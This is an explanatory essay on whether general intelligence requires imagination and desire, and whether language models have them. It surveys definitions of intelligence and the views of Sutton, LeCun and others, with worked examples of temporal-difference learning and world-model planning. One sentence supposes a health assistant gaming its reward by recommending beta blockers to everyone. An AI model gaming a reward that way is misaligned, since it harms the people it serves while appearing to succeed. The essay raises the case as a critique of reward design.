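# Does general intelligence need imagination and desire, and can language models have them?

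## What the question asks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. For several years researchers have argued over whether these models have, or could develop, general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Part of the argument is about two capacities that people have. One is desire, and the other is imagination, the ability to represent what is not in front of them, including what would happen if they acted. Some researchers think general intelligence requires both and that language models have neither. Others reply that intelligence doesn't require desire, that language models already have working versions of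 both, or that engineers can add whatever is missing.

Whether general intelligence requires imagination or desire is a separate question from whether language models lack them. Someone could think that general intelligence requires desire and that ChatGPT has some, or that ChatGPT has no desires and doesn't need them to be generally intelligent. "Intelligence", "imagination" and "desire" also have several meanings each, and choosing among them can settle the dispute before anyone considers the evidence.

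### How developers make a language model

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) describes the training procedure. Software first cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. For OpenAI's GPT-4, "metaphysics" is three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network's parameters, or weights, are numbers that start out random. Given "The cat is on the", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and at first these are no better than chance. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After billions of such steps, the network is very good at continuing any sort of text that the training material contains.

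At this stage the model has "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language", as Millière and Buckner put it, and may continue a question with more questions. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to gain more reward, a number for how good the result was. In the version that made ChatGPT usable, people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train a second network on these rankings to score answers, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that score well. Laboratories also use reinforcement learning on specific tasks, in practice environments nicknamed "gyms", according to the Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers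 are betting billions it isn't enough*.

After that, developers freeze the weights. A deployed model does not learn from a conversation the way it learned in training, but it can adapt within one. If a user gives it a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, it will supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment and responds to their results. Turning a language model into an agent mostly means running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task is finished or an error stops the process. The model's weights don't change during the loop.

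When a language model books a flight, at least three things might be called its goal: the prediction target from its initial training, the reward from its later training, and the request in the prompt. People who say that a language model has a goal, or has none, often have only one of these in mind.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by conversation. He expected that programs would one day imitate people so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4 reached this threshold by passing for human at least 30% of the time in one two-person version of the test. Turing's successors have mostly replaced the conversation with a long list of tasks, and call a machine generally intelligent if it does well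 at roughly everything that a capable person does well at.

Definitions in this family count only what a machine does. Desire and imagination then matter only if the machine can't do the tasks without them, which favours the view that desire is optional. A problem with this approach became clear in 1981, when the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a good answer to anything a judge might ask, all written in advance by a very large team. Blockhead would pass any conversational test by looking up its answers. Most philosophers refuse to call it intelligent, and conclude that how a system arrives at its answers matters too. If they are right, it is still an open question what must happen inside a machine for it to be intelligent.

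Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would cover people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. From the definitions that psychologists had given they distilled a single idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then they turned it into mathematics. Agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's intelligence is

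Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. Each μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million. Υ is the weighted sum of these expected rewards.

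A game from the paper illustrates V. The player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. "One" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. Suppose the prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and keeps halving, so that the prizes sum to 1. A player who always guesses "one" then has a V of 0.5, and a player who always guesses "none" has a V of 0.25. Computing Υ would mean repeating this for every possible environment, which is one reason nobody has done it. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the heavy weight Υ gives to simple environments. That weighting rests on Occam's razor,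 the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Neither objection concerns the goal, which is the part of the definition that prejudges the answer. Legg and Hutter considered a system that was intelligent but had no objective. They set it aside because nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical use, so their definition requires a goal. It doesn't require imagination, because they think that mentioning imagination or creativity in a definition just moves the problem to another undefined word. They prefer to treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities bring success.

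This is a minimal kind of goal, though, because it comes from outside the agent through the reward signal, much as a trainer's treats set the goal for a dog. The formula is also broader than the text around it, which describes an objective that the agent actively pursues. In the formula, an agent is a rule that gives a probability for the next symbol, given everything that came before. That fairly describes a language model, so a language model would count as an agent regardless of what, if anything, it wants, and its score would depend on the reward it collected.

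François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to use a single scale for all possible minds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but could not function on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but bad at finding the longest, presumably because their ancestors rarely needed the longest. Chollet would therefore test machines on human tasks. He would measure how efficiently they acquire new skills rather than how skilled they are, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks their developers did not know in advance, he considers the one that ends up more skilled to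 be more intelligent.

Chollet uses the ratio H(S|T) / H(S) to measure how hard it is to generalise from a task's practice examples to its test. T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S|T) is the length of the shortest description of S for someone who already has T. When the ratio is zero, the practice solution also works on the test, so the learner has nothing to adapt to. When it is near one, the practice solution is almost no help on the test.

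On desire, Chollet's scheme assumes that the system has the goal of producing skilful programs, but it does "not attempt to model why". It is odd to leave this goal unexplained, because his list of the innate knowledge that a fair test may presuppose includes the expectation that other things in the world have goals.

Under Chollet's definition, the main difficulty for language models is the amount of practice they need. He distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, a training algorithm for games is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. By the same reasoning, most of the intelligence in an LLM would belong to the training procedure, which needs a large share of the internet, and the frozen model would be the skill program. In-context learning blurs this distinction, because the frozen model does learn some tasks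 from a handful of examples. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, makes the fair point that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word.

### Senses of imagination and desire

Imagination can mean imagery, which is holding and transforming a shape or scene in mind without seeing it, as when someone counts the windows of a childhood home from memory. It can mean simulation, which is working out what an action would lead to before taking it. For example, a person who wants the bottom plate of a stack realizes that pulling it out would bring the others down, and lifts those off first. It can also mean invention, as when a parent makes up a bedtime story about a dragon.

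A system can have any of these without the others. A chess program, for example, simulates a huge number of continuations without any visual image of a board. Simulation matters most in the argument over general intelligence because it depends on a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict how a situation will change, especially in response to its own actions. Such a model lets an agent test an action internally and reject it, instead of having to take the action to learn its consequences.

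"Desire" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense, a desire is a disposition to bring something about. A woman who takes her umbrella wants, in this sense, to stay dry. A stronger sense adds a history of reward, as when a dog waits under a high chair because food has fallen from there before. In the strongest sense, a desire is a need that a living body feels, such as thirst. Something is then at stake for whoever has the desire, since a body that never gets water dies.

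The case that language models have desires gets weaker as the sense of "desire" gets stronger. A coding agent that keeps revising a program until the tests pass has at least something like a disposition to make them pass, which comes in good part from reward during training, but no language model gets thirsty. Philosophers disagree about which of these states count as desire, so the claim that language models want nothing could be plainly true or quite doubtful, depending on what the speaker means by "want".

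### What "required" can mean

Some definitions of general intelligence require particular capacities. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) say that a generally intelligent agent can perform unlimited tasks, generates new tasks for itself based on a system of values, and has a world model that reflects reality. Under this definition, a system without values of its own is not generally intelligent, however many problems it solves, and no experiment could show otherwise. A definition can reasonably do this, but the argument then has to be about why one should adopt it.

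A capacity is required in practice if no system can reach general intelligence without it, or at least none that anybody knows how to build. This is a claim about the world, and a single machine that reached general intelligence without the capacity would refute it. A capacity may also be merely useful, meaning that it helps a system reach general intelligence faster or with fewer resources, but there are other ways to get there.

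Writers switch between these without saying so, as in the debate over whether intelligence needs a body. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), devotes a chapter of its report on the future of AI research to machines with bodies. According to the chapter's summary, researchers in this tradition insist that interaction between a body and a real environment is essential to "real intelligence". The chapter later describes a body as possibly a scientific requirement for intelligence, or else an engineering requirement for particular jobs such as driving a car. For learning models of cause and effect, it calls embodiment "not strictly necessary". The association also asked researchers whether work on embodied AI needs robots or could use simulated worlds instead. Of those who answered, 52% called robotics useful and 20% called it essential. A survey that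 offered only "important" as an answer would have combined those two groups.

The word "genuine" comes up often in this debate, and what it adds depends on the kind of requirement. If the requirement is a matter of definition, "genuine intelligence needs desire" may mean only that the speaker has decided to reserve the term "genuine intelligence" for things with desires. An opponent can accept that usage and continue the argument using a different term.

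Where the claim is about practice, "genuine" can distinguish a capacity from an imitation that fails when conditions change, such as that of a student who has memorised the answer key. Millière and Buckner suggest taking the idea that an LLM is just a Blockhead as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence against it, inside the model as well as in its answers. They also warn against the Redescription Fallacy, which is to conclude that a language model cannot really be reasoning because it only predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. The low-level description may be accurate and still leave open what the whole system can do.

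If someone claims only that a capacity is useful, it hardly matters whether the capacity is genuine. For example, a substitute for desire that keeps an agent working all night can still get the task done.

People also sometimes use "genuine" to mean conscious: a genuine desire is one that somebody feels, and genuine imagery is a picture that somebody experiences. Even a thorough test of performance may not help answer whether language models have either in this sense.

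### Five answers

Most of the positions in the dispute are versions of one of these:

- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts a goal first: intelligence is about achieving goals, as in John McCarthy's old definition, and a system learns to achieve them from its own experience, which imitating text does not provide.
- Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, puts a predictive model first, because a system that cannot foresee the results of its actions cannot plan.
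- Johannes Jaeger, a biologist, puts life first, and holds that only a living thing, which has to keep itself in existence, can want anything.
- Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, hold that general intelligence needs no desires of its own.
- Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects goals and learning from experience to come on top of language models, and the large laboratories are in effect betting on the same thing.

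These views do not all answer the same question. LeCun's claim is about what works, so a language model that planned reliably in unfamiliar surroundings would be strong evidence against it. Jaeger's is about what wanting is, so better performance by machines would be little evidence for or against it. Patel can agree with Sutton about what is missing and still disagree about whether to start again without the language model. Transformer treats Sutton's and LeCun's ideas as separate bets that combine well. Trial and error works without a world model, but slowly. An agent that has a world model can avoid some errors by simulating them first.

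### What researchers expect

In the AAAI survey of March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general intelligence. Critics of language models cite this figure most often. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for LeCun's statement that making language models bigger will not be enough to reach the human level.

It partly supports him. The survey accompanied work by 24 experienced researchers that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). It drew 475 responses. According to AAAI, 67% came from academia and 19% from corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents could also choose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of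 those who chose to answer about general intelligence, not of all 475.

The wording matters more, because the question was about scaling up all current approaches, not language models alone. Someone who expects general intelligence from a language model with substantial new machinery around it could honestly have answered "unlikely". The answer also doesn't show what a respondent thought was missing, which could have been desire, imagination or reliable arithmetic. And the survey records opinion at the start of 2025. Transformer, writing after LeCun had left Meta, found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working, and attributed much of the scepticism to a hunch that such a crude method could not reach general intelligence.

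OpenAI has since made the opposite claim, that general intelligence may have arrived, or be imminent, with Astra, the model it released on 3 September 2026. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from later that month, Musser asked several researchers what the term “artificial general intelligence” (AGI) still means. Their disagreements closely match the differences between the definitions.

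Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges general intelligence by breadth. He considers a pocket calculator narrow even though it is superhuman, and thinks general intelligence arrived years before Astra, with the first, barely articulate large language models. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, judges it by efficiency, much as Chollet does. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn better from it. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. His objection is about invention, and it could be right even if Astra predicts the results of its actions very well, and whether or not it wants anything.

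## The case that intelligence starts from a goal and experience

Richard Sutton thinks language models start from the wrong place, regardless of how they score on tests. He made the argument at length in September 2025, when Patel interviewed him for about an hour in *Richard Sutton*. His argument begins with a definition from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The word "computational" excludes other sources of success, such as physical strength or wealth. The definition also excludes anything that has no goals, which Sutton calls "just a behaving system".

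Sutton thinks there is no right thing to say for a speaker who isn't trying to achieve anything, just as there is no best road for a driver who isn't going anywhere. A system without right answers can't discover that it has given a wrong one, so it has nothing to learn from while it is in use. For a reinforcement learner, the right action is the one that brings reward, and the learner finds out during normal use whether the reward arrives. Sutton even denies that training gives a language model prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and he sees nothing in the set-up that would count as the truth.

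Patel answered that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that a real goal involves changing something in the world, and predicting a token doesn't affect which token arrives.

Anyone who defines intelligence differently can reject the first step. The step about learning is an empirical claim, and it is too strong because Sutton himself describes learning that needs no goal. A system without a goal can still predict what will happen next and check the prediction against what happens. It could learn what the world is like this way, but not what to do. Sutton therefore needs a separate argument about prediction to show that language models learn neither.

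### Predicting people and predicting events

Sutton says a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. If asked what happens when a glass rolls off a table, a model will write that the glass breaks because that is what people write. In his view, the network mimics people, who have a model of the world.

Patel pointed out that a user can ask a language model to predict how someone will respond to a remark. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but denied that the answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model would not be surprised by what happened. By surprise he means a change in the system rather than a feeling. If the person responds quite differently, nothing in the model adjusts so that it would do better next time. Patel then brought up training, where the network does guess the next token and adjusts when the guess is wrong.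 Sutton replied that the token in training is what the model ought to say, which makes it an action rather than the world's response to an action.

That reply doesn't fit the first stage of training very well. A transcript contains both sides of a conversation, and a lab notebook records both what the chemist did and what happened, so a network that learns to continue such texts also learns to predict replies and results. But at that stage the network learns only from what other people tried, and doesn't try anything itself to see what happens. This version of the objection is harder to answer, though it applies only to the initial training, since in later reinforcement learning the model acts and gets a score for the outcome.

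Sutton is right, at least about the mechanism, that language models don't change in use. A deployed model's weights "never change", as he put it in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He objects to this because of what he and Javed, his former student, call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds, and two equally complex systems can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations suited to its part of the world, and nobody can supply these in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning how the company works and what a particular client likes. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the theoretical consequence that learning in such a world is endless adaptation rather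 than a search for the best solution, which could end.

Sequoia's interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies get good results by training mostly in simulation and then adjusting for the road. Javed pointed to the number of engineers involved. They build the simulator, find where it differs from the road and fix it, so they are learning from experience on the car's behalf. He doesn't object to a simulator that an agent learns for itself, because the agent can correct it.

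### An agent with four parts

Sutton would build a system around a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues throughout the system's life. The system's task is to change its actions to get more reward. Its knowledge is also about the stream, covering which events follow which and what will happen if it takes a particular action. It can therefore test that knowledge by comparing its predictions with what happens next.

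Perception turns raw sensation into a state, which is the agent's estimate of its current situation. A policy picks an action for that state. A value function scores how well things are going by predicting future reward. The fourth part, the transition model, predicts what an action will lead to, and it covers abstract matters as well as physics. Sutton's example was Patel's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton. The agent learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small part.

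Imagination, in the sense of simulation, enters Sutton's account through the transition model, which is a world model. "You have to be able to imagine," he told Sequoia. He also said that he knew of no system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he expected somebody to find a counterexample. MuZero is a fair counterexample. This DeepMind program learned chess and Go without being told the rules, and it searched ahead using what it had learned. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered itself.

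The value function lets a distant goal guide the present moment. The founder of a company may wait ten years for a payout, and a chess player gets nothing until the game ends. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, which he invented. In its simplest form the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the value of the current state, s′ is the next state, r is any reward received on the way there, and α sets how far the estimate moves at each step. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent expected at s and the sum of the reward it received and what it expects at s′. Most versions also shrink V(s′) slightly so that earlier rewards count for more.

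Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so that V is its estimate of the chance of winning. From position A, which has a value of 0.50, it captures a bishop and reaches position B, which has a value of 0.70. No reward has come yet, and α is 0.1, so the value of A rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. The positive difference also makes the program more likely to capture the bishop from A in future. But the bishop was bait, and the opponent mates at once. The loss gives a reward of 0 and no state follows it, so the value of B falls to 0.70 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.70) = 0.63.

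Suppose the program takes the bishop and loses in the next two games as well. B drops to 0.57 and then 0.51, while A rises to 0.53. In the fourth game the capture leads from a position worth 0.53 to one worth 0.51. The difference is now negative, so the rule begins to discourage the capture. The program learned this from its losses, without being told that the bishop was bait or what to play instead. It could learn only because winning brought a reward and losing did not. If every result had brought 0 and all values had started at 0, the bracket would have stayed at 0.

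Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used this method to play backgammon. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also had a value function, but its training fitted the values to each game's final result, not to the value of the next position. Sutton admires how patiently AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position. These are strong results for learning from experience, but the games are small worlds with fixed rules. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that MuZero's method had produced a separate specialist for each game. Sutton answered that its makers hadn't been trying to build a single agent that could play them all. But he doesn't see learning in one situation improving performance in others: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in which he said that most existing reinforcement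 learning algorithms can't learn continually either. His own field's methods therefore share much of what he finds wrong with language models.

### The Era of Experience

In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, a former student of his who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The paper divides recent AI into three periods, according to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, GPT-3 began the era of human data, and AlphaProof began the era of experience in 2024. AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that learns to prove theorems by working with a formal proof checker. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, it learned briefly from human proofs and then generated over 100 million more proof steps on its own. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024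 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The proof checker is a good example of a reward that comes from the environment, because it accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how convincing a person finds it. But AlphaProof is an awkward example for Sutton because it combines AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model, which he considers a bad place to start.

*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes the paper's four predictions about how new agents will differ from present ones. The agents will operate over long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They will act on and observe their surroundings, not just talk with people. Their rewards will come from what happens in those surroundings and not from "human prejudgement", and they will plan and reason about experience in terms that are not solely human.

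The change in rewards is the most directly relevant to goals. In the training that made ChatGPT usable, people judged an answer before anyone had acted on it. Silver and Sutton want answers to be judged by their results, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or test results for a tutor. People's opinions may still count if they have experienced the consequences, for example if they rate a cake after eating it rather than after reading the recipe.

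But a heart rate becomes a goal only when somebody decides that it should go down. The paper proposes a high-level objective that represents what people want, and a reward function beneath it that selects and combines measurements to serve that objective. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that the paper doesn't explain which measurements should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should revise the choice. Engineers can't leave these details until afterwards, because a health assistant rewarded for low heart rates could collect the reward by recommending beta blockers to everybody.

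### What the two men have built since

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. He hopes to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge of all kinds without large amounts of human data, much as AlphaZero discovered chess strategy. In April, *Quem é David Silver* (Exame, 2026) reported that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion and had no established product. The company made Google Cloud its supplier of computing power in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported its latest senior hires. These developments don't show whether Silver is right.

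Sutton and Javed announced their own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes its first result. The standard way to train a network, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so when a stream of data mixes signal with noise, the network learns the noise too. Oak Lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns to credit only the signals that predict something. In the lab's own tests, it learned the real pattern where gradient descent failed.

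Related ideas might help with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before when it trains on something new. Sutton would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. This would remove an obstacle to learning while in use. But it would help a system that only makes predictions just as much, so even complete success would support Sutton's claim about experience without settling his claim about goals.

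Oak Lab's long-term goal is to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

### Learning within a conversation

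Patel described a language model that writes out one approach to a maths problem, calls it the wrong idea and starts again, and he asked whether this wasn't the flexibility that Sutton found missing. Sutton repeated that the models make no changes based on what happens. Patel's example was easy for him to answer, because nothing outside the model had happened. A coding agent is a harder case. It runs a program, gets an error message and writes something different as a result, so in the everyday sense it does change what it does based on what happens.

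When Sequoia's interviewers pressed the same point, Javed conceded much of it. He agreed that new text in the context puts a model into a new state, and that the model learned in training to predict differently in different states. He insists only that the weights must be able to change too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the context of Google's old flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. Software can also save notes from one session for the next.

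Javed thinks this is not enough, and he supports his view with an example from medicine. People who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains have revised something that had been true for decades, and he wants machines that can do the same. Sutton adds that a language model got all its concepts from changes to its weights, and he sees no reason why that should happen only once.

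Neither of them has shown that long contexts and saved notes are not enough, and researchers can measure how well these work. Frozen weights are also more an industry practice than an inherent limit of language models. Javed counts the code-completion model of Cursor, a programming tool, as an example of continual learning, because the company updates its weights with data from many users. He considers the method inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the others.

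### Whether children imitate

Patel also argued that people begin much as language models do. He said that children try to make the sounds their mothers make, say words before they understand them, and learn from results only later. Sutton disagreed. He pointed to the first six months of life, when babies wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy. He said psychologists know of basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but of none for imitation. He added that school comes late in a person's life and late in human history, and that squirrels learn without it.

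The two men mean different things by imitation. Training a network by imitation means showing it the exact output it should have produced. In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton contrasted this with a child learning to say "Paris". The child hears the sound, but no one can show the child which muscles to move, and Javed added that Sutton's movements would make a different sound in another person's mouth. The child has to find the right movements by trying.

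The example supports Sutton on the mechanism, but imitation still plays a large part, because the child is trying to make a sound that came from somebody else. In reinforcement learning terms, copying has supplied the goal. The problem with muscles also doesn't apply to a language model, because its output is text, and a written sentence shows exactly what to produce.

Patel then brought up Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. An Arctic hunter has to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. No one could work all of that out alone, so in Henrich's account each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on their methods. Sutton accepted the account but called such copying "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. By 2026 he called learning from others "extremely important" but still denied that it is supervised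 learning.

Sutton and Patel still disagree about which achievements need explaining. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "a small veneer". Patel wants to explain what people can do that squirrels can't, such as going to the moon. Neither cited an experiment with infants. If general intelligence has to include solving problems that only people solve, Patel's emphasis seems better, though Sutton's would be more useful for building a household robot.

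### Where the goal comes from

An engineer who programs a reward of 1 for winning and a user who types "win this game" are both telling the machine what to do, so it is not obvious why only the engineer should count as giving it a goal.

Sutton's argument needs a standard by which actions go well or badly, but the agent doesn't have to set that standard itself. "The reward function is arbitrary," he told Patel. In chess the reward is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He would add a reward for coming to understand the environment better, which is a form of intrinsic motivation. No agent chooses any of these rewards for itself. The squirrel's came from evolution and AlphaZero's from DeepMind, although those who trace wanting to the needs of a living body see a great difference between the two. *The Oak Architecture*,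 Sutton's outline of his design, lets the agent pose its own subtasks, but they serve a reward that comes from outside the agent.

Patel asked whether the language model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad didn't have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because it is a matter of calculation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. But he granted that such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". Given that concession, the lack of a goal is an objection to networks that have had only their initial training, not to language models in general.

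Unlike an instruction, a reward scores each attempt, and the learning rule turns the score into a lasting change. An instruction specifies what the user wants but leaves the model to judge whether it has succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. That limit matters less where a proof checker or software tests can evaluate the output. There is no such checker for running a company or advising a patient, but Sutton's agent would be no better off there until somebody had decided what to reward.

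## The case that an intelligent system must predict the results of its actions

The transition model is one of four parts in Sutton's agent, and the central part of Yann LeCun's design. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small model of the outside world and of their own possible actions in their heads, which lets them try out alternatives and prepare for a situation before it arises. AI researchers usually trace world models back to Craik, according to a Chinese overview of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026).

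Since the 1950s, control engineers have chosen a machine's actions by predicting their results. They write an equation that predicts the machine's next state from its present state and a possible action, try several actions in the equation, and apply the one with the best predicted result. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes the same procedure, except that the system learns the equation, mostly by watching the world.

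LeCun's main evidence is how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas the AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, plus billions of simulated ones. LeCun thinks the teenager learns faster because they already know how heavy objects move, and so can foresee that taking a bend too fast will cause a skid. A system without that knowledge may have to skid thousands of times to learn this.

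This makes a world model very useful, but perhaps a system with enough practice could do without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took roughly that position in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model and that a machine can behave intelligently just by sensing and responding. LeCun's design is one way a machine could use a world model, but a theorem from 2025 bears more directly on whether every general agent needs one.

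### LeCun's design

The design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what could happen next, either naturally or after a series of actions. The actor proposes those actions. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states. The cost module reduces any state to a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort. The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task, for example by making perception pick out the relevant features.

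The cost module is the design's counterpart of desire. LeCun compares one of its two parts, the intrinsic cost, to pain, pleasure and hunger. In a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low or a motor overheats, and fall when the robot stands upright, has company or encounters something new. LeCun insists that training must never change the intrinsic cost, because an agent that could revise its own drives might drift towards bad behaviour.

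The other part, the critic, learns to predict the later intrinsic cost. Training takes a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost some time afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost. A cup at the edge of a table does no harm yet, but a critic could learn from experience that such cups often fall. The critic plays the same role as Sutton's value function, except that it predicts discomfort instead of reward.

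LeCun presents intrinsic objectives as an alternative to external rewards. This differs from Sutton's approach less than it seems to, because an engineer chooses both the intrinsic cost and the reward. More importantly, LeCun's cost module can evaluate imagined states as well as real ones.

The agent can sometimes act without imagining the results. In what LeCun calls Mode 1, a policy picks an action directly from the current state. In Mode 2, the agent simulates several courses of action and compares them. Mode 2 is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can think through only one difficult task at a time. But training can teach the policy to copy the plans that Mode 2 produces. The agent can then do the same task without deliberating, much as an experienced driver changes gear.

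### Choosing between imagined outcomes

In Mode 2, the agent looks for the actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1] that make the following sum as small as possible:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

Pred is the world model. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state, which then goes back in with the next action. C is the cost of a state:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

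Each ICᵢ is one of the fixed drives, and each TCⱼ is one of the critic's predictions. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the agent can give most weight to its battery at one moment and to an errand at another.

Suppose a robot has to move a full cup of coffee onto a coaster 10 cm away, and plans two steps ahead. Each predicted state gets one penalty point for every centimetre between the cup and the coaster, plus extra points if there is coffee on the table. The actor proposes either one quick shove or two gentle pushes. The world model predicts that the shove will put the cup on the coaster in the first step but spill some coffee, which will still be on the table in the second. It predicts that the gentle pushes will leave the cup 6 cm away after the first step and 3 cm away after the second, with nothing spilt.

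If the penalty for a spill is 2, the shove has a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and the pushes have a total of 6 + 3 = 9, so the robot shoves the cup. If the penalty for a spill is 10, the shove's total rises to 20 and the pushes' total is still 9, so the robot pushes gently. The robot makes the same predictions in both cases, but it acts differently because the penalty for a spill has changed.

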